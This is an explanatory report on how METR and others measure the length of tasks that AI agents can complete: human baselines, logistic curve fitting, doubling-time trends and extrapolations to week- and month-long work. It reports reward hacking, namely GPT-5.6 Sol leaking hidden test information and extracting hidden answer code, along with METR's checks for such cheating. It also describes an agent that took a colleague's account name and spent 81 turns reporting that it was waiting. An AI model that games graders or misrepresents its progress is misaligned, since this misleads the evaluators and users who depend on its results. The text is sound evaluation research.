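# AI performance on tasks that take people weeks: evidence and measurement

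## What it means for an AI to do weeks of human work

AI systems can now work through long assignments in software, data analysis and research. Researchers usually measure the size of an assignment by the time a skilled person would need for it. If an AI system writes a program that would take a programmer three weeks, it has done three weeks of human work, however long the system itself took. This convention comes mostly from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out complex tasks autonomously. Models were improving fast on the standard tests, called benchmarks, but it was unclear what a score meant outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed the 50% time horizon, the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) counts a month of work as 167 hours,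 which makes a week about 40.

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when it repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, and uses the result to choose the next. This requires software, called a harness or scaffold, that carries out the actions, returns the results, keeps track of what has happened and handles failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model and the harness together. That is the safest way to read any score, since either part can cause a poor result. Before measuring a new model, METR's staff try it on a small practice set, choose a harness that suits it and fix failures caused by the set-up, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

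### Human time, running time and steps

A "long" task may be one that would take a person a long time, one that keeps the agent running for a long time, or one that takes many steps. These three measures of length differ more than one might expect.

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours and $251 rebuilding gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or about 6 to 49 hours of human work for each hour the agent ran. This comparison is rough because the human time was estimated rather than measured, and the top of the range is more than eight times the bottom.

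Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. METR attributes this partly to raw coding speed but largely to agents taking fewer actions, because an agent can often write in one go what a person would write, run and revise, and it has less to look up. A time horizon of two hours therefore describes how difficult the work is, measured by how long it takes people, not how long an agent can run unattended.

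Running time on its own is weak evidence of how much an agent has accomplished, because an agent can run for a long time without making progress. Step counts have the same problem unless they are compared with the number of steps the task needed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions that would complete it under the best possible plan. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes eight actions, including searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and checking out. An agent that takes fifty clicks to do this has worked inefficiently, and the task's intrinsic horizon is still eight.

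Wang, Wen and colleagues also distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run. Repeated failures, they note, can turn a task that requires twenty operations into a run of eighty. In one of their examples, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It changed its own account name to the colleague's, sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the agent never copied the code, and the only two actions that changed anything outside the agent were mistakes.

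### What counts as one task

A long task, in METR's sense, is a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split up. Its standard example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Someone who solves 1,000 separate mathematics problems at an hour each has also worked for 1,000 hours, but METR would call this a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The problems are independent, so 1,000 people (or 1,000 copies of a model) could take one each and finish in about an hour.

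Not everyone draws the boundary there. Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthen their test tasks in two ways. They insert extra steps that no plan could skip, or they join several independent tasks into one. For joined tasks the required number of actions is the sum of the parts plus an overhead:

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ + ε

Here each h is the length of one part, and ε covers the actions needed to switch between parts and to check that work on one has not spoiled another. For example, a robot arm that stacks cubes and then moves a cylinder may have to check that the cubes are still standing. When ε is close to zero, METR's objection holds and the joined task is just a collection of short ones. If the parts interfere with each other, the joined task is harder than the same parts done separately, and it seems fair to call it long.

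Large software projects fall between work that divides into short, separate tasks and work that requires weeks of connected thought. An engineer can rebuild much of a program piece by piece, by picking a failing test, finding out what the original program does in that case, writing code that does the same, and checking that nothing else has broken. A large team of engineers who each stayed only a few days might complete a surprising amount of a months-long project this way, though the result could be ugly and hard to maintain. The gotree toolkit has more than 40 commands, which at least suggests that it divides well. If so, "2 to 17 weeks" is a reasonable figure for the total labour but overstates the longest stretch of connected thought the job requires. Other weeks-long work, such as settling the basic design of a system whose parts all depend on one another, is much harder to divide, so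 success on one kind of work is limited evidence about the other.

### Tasks, jobs and newcomers

A job involves more than the kind of task METR measures. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, with results that a program can check, and they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and meeting standards that no program can score. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, so a figure from programming can't be assumed to hold for law or accounting. The mismatch is worse for longer tasks. Writing for METR, a lead researcher on the time-horizon paper points out that most of the tasks on which people spend months require collaboration.

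How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. These people are new to the project, like a recent hire or a freelance contractor, whereas an experienced employee already knows the code, the team's past decisions and whom to ask. Suppose a fault in a billing system would take a contractor two days to repair and the engineer who maintains the system an hour. An agent that repairs it has done two days of the contractor's work but only an hour of the engineer's. METR therefore warns that an 8-hour time horizon does not mean an agent can do 8 hours of an established professional's work.

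Some of the missing knowledge could surely be written into the instructions, but the software blogger ezyang (2026) doubts that a prompt can include all of it, because some of the information comes only from talking to people. Even a model that could learn on the job would have to build up context the way engineers do, by reading code, having conversations and finishing projects, and it could gain experience of putting a feature into production only by doing it. The gap between a newcomer and a long-standing team member probably narrows on longer tasks, since a contractor who spends two months on a project is unfamiliar with it only at first. The gap is unlikely to close, because some of what the team member knows comes from earlier projects.

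### How much a person helps

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on how developers should set an agent's independence, treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, because a capable agent may still work under close supervision and a mediocre one may run unsupervised. It sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A coarser scale with three levels is enough for judging long tasks.

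In the most autonomous setup, a person gives the agent a specification once and then leaves it alone until it finishes or runs out of budget. MirrorCode works this way, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) stresses that there is no human in the loop. But working alone is easier when the specification is detailed. An agent rebuilding a program has an exact target because its version must produce the same output as the original. Few people who commission weeks of work can state what they want that precisely.

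In the middle case, the agent plans and does the work, and a person occasionally supplies a correction, a hint or a decision. The number of interventions matters, as does how much each one helps. A hint that saves the agent from a wrong design in the first hour may contribute more to the result than everything the agent does for the rest of the day.

At the far end, a person directs the agent throughout, deciding what comes next, assigning one piece at a time and checking each result. The agent may write nearly all of the code in such a project, but it has not done the project by itself, because the person supplied the plan and most of the judgement.

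Public descriptions often don't specify how much human help an AI gets. In *Research acceleration*, a report on its own use of agents, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. "Under human direction" could mean one clear brief or a conversation every ten minutes. It is similarly unclear whether an agent with a three-year time horizon would match a person who works for three years with a manager's regular feedback or one who works entirely alone. METR's author says there is no right answer, since none of METR's tasks involves back-and-forth with a human.

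### Five claims

"AI can do weeks of human work" may therefore mean any of the following:

1. Agents can complete some week-long tasks at least once.
2. They can complete most week-long tasks about half the time.
3. They can complete them dependably.
4. They can do so without help.
5. Their doing so creates economic value.

A single sound example is enough to show that AI agents can do weeks of human work at least once. The gotree rebuild is a good candidate, but there are three reasons to doubt that it is sound. The estimate of how long the work would take a person could be too high. The program is open source, so the model may have seen the original code in training. The best rebuilds passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI calls near-perfect but concedes is not strictly a solution.

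Establishing that an AI succeeds half the time requires a fair sample of tasks, a human time for each, and repeated attempts that count the failures. A collection of impressive successes is not enough. METR makes six runs per task. Sampling is the hard part, because benchmark builders mostly choose tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two, and AI companies can train on any task that a program can grade. A 50% success rate could mean that an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the others, or that it has an even chance on every task. METR reports that real agents fall somewhere between. The difference is large for users, who would benefit from learning which tasks to delegate in the first case and from trying again in the second.

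Dependability takes far more work to show. A METR author thinks that some work, where errors are costly and hard to spot, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them broken or unfair. For week-long tasks, timing one person once on each would take 300 weeks of skilled labour, close to six years. Evidence about dependability is more likely to come from records of real use, where somebody checks the work and notes any errors, or from studies of how errors build up over a run.

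Unattended benchmark runs show directly whether agents can work without help, but only on the tidy tasks that suit benchmarks. Records from inside companies cover messier work, and they can show the same thing if they note when people stepped in. OpenAI compiles such figures, grouping its researchers' requests by the estimated time a human would need and noting which involved an intervention. However, fewer interventions do not necessarily mean less human effort. METR's author expects that an agent which needs half as many interventions will fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. For example, five thirty-minute corrections take a person two and a half hours, the same as ten fifteen-minute ones.

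Economic value depends on what people get done with agents and the resources they use, including the hours they put into writing prompts, waiting, checking output and finishing by hand. Activity figures are a poor measure of this value. OpenAI, for example, describes the amount of code its researchers produce as easy to gather and hard to interpret. Controlled trials provide better evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which the organisers randomly assigned people to one of two models and gave each person eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a program run faster. Such a trial can show how much more a person achieves with a better model, even though the agent never works alone. Only data on finished products, prices and employment can show whether the gain reaches customers or wages.

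## How time horizons are measured

METR estimates an AI agent's time horizon by timing people on a set of tasks, running the agent on the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the paper that introduced the measure, describes the full procedure. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks and corrected an error in the curve fitting, but the method is otherwise much the same.

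### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks. HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, supplied 97 of them, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66. Each is a single step that takes a person 1 to 30 seconds, because models from before 2023 failed almost everything longer and would otherwise have had no measurable horizon.

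In one of the shortest tasks, the agent must pick out the shell script from four files named run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. This takes a person about three seconds. In a long task, the agent receives a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data. The agent must make the program 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without breaking anything the program already does. This takes a skilled person about eight hours.

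The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks are tidier than most real work. To measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated each task on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether it is novel, uses up a limited resource or needs real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point. Agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so messiness seems to lower the horizon without slowing its growth. But even the messier tasks were cleaner than a typical research project, so this finding may not apply to such projects.

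### Timing people

To get a human baseline, METR times contractors as they attempt a task, records their screens, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The human task length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For example, if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. People's times on a task tend to differ by multiples, with a few very slow attempts, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average. According to METR, ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

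In RE-Bench, by contrast, people get eight hours to score as high as they can, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

Leaving out failed attempts is debatable. Of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues argue that many failures had causes that don't apply to an AI, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored, or giving up early because the payment scheme made it worth moving on. But if someone works for six hours and fails, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, and dropping the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. When the researchers fitted their curve to the contractors' own results, they got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though contractors could be paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially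 low.

The times are also noisy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, as with most of the longest tasks, METR's researchers estimate its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Many of the tasks at the top of the range are probably shorter than estimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but the true effect could be between 0% and 60%.

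People's familiarity with the work matters even more. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from one of METR's code repositories to both contractors and the staff who maintain that repository. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict, so METR compares its horizons with the work of a newcomer.

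### Running the agents and checking for cheating

METR now runs each agent six times on every task, down from eight in the original paper. A run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A scoring program then marks the run as a pass or fail. If a task is scored on a scale, the run passes when its score reaches a threshold that represents human performance.

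An agent can pass the grader without doing the intended task, for example by copying the expected answer from a file. This is called cheating or reward hacking, and such passes don't count. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, then several people review the flagged runs and decide the scores. Staff also check that the agent had enough tokens to finish. The whole evaluation usually takes at least a week or two, although the roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day.

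### From pass rates to a horizon

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human task length, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is one half. A larger b means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. For each agent, METR's software finds the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Because some tasks are variants of one another, each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

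The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Setting P to 0.8 and rearranging gives:

b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

METR originally measured the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The ratio is 5.48, within the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found across models. Since log₂ 5.48 is about 2.45, the slope b is 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.56. With that slope, GPT-5 would complete about 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, 24% of tasks four times as long, and 9% of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week.

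Suppose a later model has the same slope and a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Its 80% horizon would be 40 / 5.48, or about 7.3 hours. So a model that completes half of week-long tasks would reach 80% only on tasks that take a person about a day. To reach 80% on week-long tasks, it would need a 50% horizon of about 219 hours, or five and a half working weeks.

The slope varies between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, so its curve is much flatter than the one in the example. With that slope, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about four hours.

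### How much the fit can move the result

METR calculates its error bars by bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.6, this produced an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

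The choice of curve adds uncertainty that these intervals leave out. If an agent occasionally fails very easy tasks, the fitted logistic curve is flatter, which can raise the 50% horizon. In one test, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve its performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Across a range of reasonable curves, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Other models' horizons varied less because they were further from the length of the suite's longest tasks.

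A few tasks can affect the measured horizon as much as the curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, where the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's analyst suspects that the drop just reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a handful of tasks.

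The 80% horizon is also disputed. Most of the alternative curves that METR tried raise it, while *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of the same data, concludes that METR's 80% figures overstate current ability by roughly a factor of ten. The reanalysis accounts for differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length. It argues that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty, and that an agent that does well on typical tasks may still fail the hard ones.

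### The trend up to early 2026

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). In their fit, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy, or contractors take twice as long as they should on every task, every model's horizon rises together and the slope barely changes. Errors that vary with task length distort the slope more. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from open-source software, they got a doubling time of around 70 days. The human times there were annotators' estimates, and four tasks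 estimated to take under 15 minutes took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating how long easy tasks take makes weaker models look less capable than they are, so later progress looks faster.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. METR retested 14 models, and the table gives the 50% horizons of five of them in minutes, with 95% intervals.

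| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On the new task suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (about 4.3 months), and for models released since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. At 131 days, horizons grow almost sevenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at 207 days. Part of the change comes from the tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% on the new suite, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones. Over the whole period since 2019, the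 doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models.

Other evidence suggests the faster pace is at least partly real. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the new figures, notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for general ability, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024.

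In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting software by removing a penalty on steep curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for the strongest models are somewhat too high. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes includes the correction. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from late 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes when METR first evaluated it on the old suite. By October 2026 the largest estimate in the series was 17.4 hours, for a model released in April, but METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the suite contains too few long tasks.

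### Why an exponential

A straight line on a logarithmic plot is an exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential because it explained at least 96% of the variation, whereas a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, fitted poorly. With only 12 leading models, more flexible curves would have risked fitting noise. An S-curve, which levels off, looks like an exponential in its early part, so until growth slows, the data can't show whether there is a ceiling or where it is.

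In the Bayesian reanalysis, four shapes of growth, some of them faster than exponential, fitted METR's data equally well but gave different forecasts. Models were forecast to reach a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 if growth stayed exponential, and between July 2028 and March 2032 on one of the faster curves.

*How to game the METR plot* raises the more basic objection that the exponential follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, because a new model that solves one more task is nearly certain to continue the trend. This is partly right. Task lengths in the suite span a huge range, so each further slice of the suite that a model solves multiplies its horizon rather than adding a fixed number of hours, and steady gains in the score appear as exponential growth. But the formula doesn't guarantee steady gains, and the line would have gone flat if models had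 stopped improving on the suite in 2024.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a time horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. They chose a month partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long, so an AI with this horizon might be able to learn its way around a project as they do. Their central estimate for when AI would reach this horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 moved the estimate to 2027 or even late 2026.

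The projected date of a one-month horizon depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, which is eight doublings short of a month. Those doublings would take 4.8 years at 218 days each, the rate that Kwa and colleagues used for this illustration. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, but if each doubling took twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

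Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, refitted METR's data in October 2026 and found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. Their two lines, one fitted to models since 2023 and the other to models since 2019, reach the following 50% horizons:

| Human task length | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | December 2026 | November 2027 |
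| Working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | November 2028 |

The time horizon at 80% success would reach one month between September 2028 and August 2030. These dates are extrapolated from data on models released through April 2026.

So far, forecasts from the older trend have been too low. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to models released before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code, and compared it with the eight leading models that came later. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher revisits a forecast she made when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she guessed 24. METR measured 12 hours in February and 17.4 hours for the April model. If growth continued at a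 similar rate, the year-end horizon would be well above her guess.

The recent fast growth in time horizons might not continue. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used little of their computing power, but the commentary predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once the training takes up a large share. Growth could instead accelerate, according to the commentary, if AI speeds up AI research.

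Even if the pace holds, extrapolating the trend to 167 hours assumes that month-long tasks are just longer versions of the ones in METR's suite. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and none that requires the collaboration typical of months-long work. METR acknowledges that it has never precisely defined the population from which it draws its tasks, and that different reasonable ways of extending the suite could give quite different trends. An agent might therefore reach the projected horizon on month-long programming exercises but still fail most month-long projects.

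### Horizons without human timings

Timing people is the most expensive part of the method, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses estimates from language models instead. WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as recognising which of five shapes is hidden in a cloud of points. Its creator asked four language models to estimate how long a median AI researcher, working without AI, would need to reach each of five scores on every problem. He then fitted the same kind of logistic curve.

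The resulting horizons rise from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 37.7 hours, nearly a full working week, for Claude Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of 4.8 months. The growth rate is close to METR's, which is encouraging given that the tasks are different. But the horizons are much longer than METR's. GPT-5's horizon of 14.5 hours is about four times METR's January figure, and Claude Opus 4.6's is about three times METR's.

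The week-long figure deserves little weight. The benchmark's creator estimated how long people would need for three of the problems before looking at the language models' predictions. His estimates were lower by a factor of three for the easiest score and a factor of eight for the hardest. Rescaling the horizons to match his estimates brings them down to roughly METR's level and lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months. His estimates are also guesses, and nobody has timed a person on any of the problems.

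The results also cast some doubt on using human time to measure difficulty. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when calculated from the hardest scores than from the easiest, though the two should match. Errors in the predicted times may explain the difference. Problems that take a person equally long may also not be equally hard for an AI. Writing a lot of routine code and finding one clever idea might each take a researcher two days, but an agent would probably have a much larger advantage on the routine code.

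## Measuring tasks longer than a working day

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model usually passes and others it usually fails. In 2025 it had enough of both. The tasks used for the original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR, and the leading models had horizons of about one to five hours. By early 2026 the best models could complete most of the tasks, and their horizons became much harder to estimate precisely.

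### Too few long tasks

METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR found that the extra tasks narrowed the error bars, with the top of Claude Opus 4.5's falling from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reported, which is why METR distrusts horizons above that length. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, was the first model to reach a horizon that long.

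Five tasks are too few to distinguish between strong models. With the slope calculated earlier for GPT-5, a model with a 40-hour horizon would pass about 68% of its runs on 16-hour tasks, and a model with an 80-hour horizon would pass about 79%. If all five of the longest tasks took exactly 16 hours, the weaker model would complete 3.4 of them on average and the stronger one 3.9. Doubling the horizon from one week of work to two would therefore add only about half a completed task, a difference that a single broken task could hide. Shorter tasks would help even less, because both models would pass most of them.

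In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. A correction to the fitting software two weeks later lowered the estimate to about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) but changed earlier models' horizons less. METR gives this as an example of how results become more sensitive to analysis choices as models approach the upper limit of what its task suite can measure.

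The task-by-task results are easier to interpret than the horizon. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, solved ten in only some of its runs, and never solved the other five. It could clearly do some work that takes a person more than a working day, but it was unreliable at such work overall. Whether its horizon is estimated at 6 hours or 60 depends on how a curve is fitted to those results.

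METR's horizon estimates for the strongest models are erratic partly because METR fits a separate slope for each model, and a model that passes nearly every task provides little data for estimating its slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared this method with one that METR had also tried, in which all models share one slope. They fitted the curves to part of the data and checked how well each method predicted the rest. The shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures. It makes the strongest models' horizons less erratic, but it assumes that their success falls off with task length in the same way as weaker models' does.

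In mid-2026, METR's list had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or for Claude Opus 4.7, the model that rebuilt gotree. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it can stand behind, so the longest published horizon isn't necessarily that of the most capable model.

### Human times for long tasks

A longer task is only useful for measuring AI performance if we know how long it takes a person. About four people typically attempt each of METR's tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. For 29% of tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it couldn't obtain human times or judged them invalid, for instance when too few people succeeded. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times.

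The cost explains much of this. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled labour, nearly a working month, to measure the length of one task. About half of the contractors' attempts in the original study failed, and at that rate METR would get usable times from only two of the four attempts.

Two timed attempts at a task would still leave a lot of doubt about its true length. The geometric mean of two attempts falls within a factor of about 2.2 of the true length 80% of the time, given the threefold spread METR found in individual attempts and assuming independent errors. A task measured at 40 hours might therefore take anywhere from 18 to 87 hours. Expert estimates are even less accurate.

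### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR (2026) ran into a different problem, cheating, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. In one task, it put code into its interim submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

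The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Excluding the cheating runs removes several informative long tasks, because no other runs on them remain. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five and a half years of full-time work. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At the 131-day doubling time METR measured in January, models would take about 20 months to improve by that much.

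Each of the three rules can misstate the model's ability. Counting a run with cheating as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Counting the run as a success assumes that the model could have done the task honestly, but the run provides no evidence of that. Leaving the run out avoids both assumptions, but if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining tasks are easier and the horizon is overestimated. For someone who wants to delegate work, 11.3 hours is probably the most useful figure, since a person would still have to do any task on which the agent cheated.

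METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It also thinks that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems a sensible way to judge one model, but because the judgment relied partly on the trend, the model can't serve as new evidence for the trend.

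OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Why the trend is sturdier than the horizons

METR fits its curves as if each human time were exact, even when it comes from two successful attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons changed considerably more.

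Random errors in the human times mattered least. Including them widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, presumably because overestimates for some tasks often offset underestimates for others. Errors shared by all the tasks do not cancel out. For example, METR's contractors might be consistently slower than the skilled worker readers have in mind. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

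METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates time horizons. Counting them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which would take Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between 15 and 18. METR's own rough correction for overestimated task lengths would lower the horizons by about 30%, so if both adjustments are right, they roughly cancel.

These results fit Kwa and colleagues' view that the slope is more trustworthy than any single horizon, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose METR's measured times are c times too long on every task. Each model's measured horizon is then also c times too long:

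log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + log₂ c

If every estimate is too high by the same factor, all the points on METR's logarithmic plot move up by the same distance and the slope of the line stays the same. For example, if the factor is 2, a rise from 2 to 16 hours appears as a rise from 4 to 32 hours, which is still three doublings.

An error that changes with task length does alter the slope. In the simplest case, the measured time equals c × (true time)ᵏ, where k differs from 1. Then:

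log₂(measured horizon) = k × log₂(true horizon) + log₂ c

measured doubling time = true doubling time / k

METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, an error of this kind that ErnestScribbler could not test for. For example, k would be 0.8 if METR timed one-hour tasks correctly but the people who attempted its longest tasks finished in 16 hours what would take a typical contractor 32. Models that had really progressed from 1-hour to 32-hour tasks would then seem to have reached only 16 hours, a rise of four doublings instead of five. Progress would be faster than it looks, because a measured doubling time of 4 months would really be 3.2 months.

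The bias could also be in the opposite direction. METR's contractors on software tasks have more experience than those on machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and the eight-hour RE-Bench problems are all machine-learning research. If less experienced people timed a larger share of the long tasks, those tasks would seem longer than they are and the trend would look too steep. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to check this. Records of which contractor attempted which task would presumably be enough, since they would make it possible to compare the same people on short and long tasks.

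### Whether equal ratios mean equal progress

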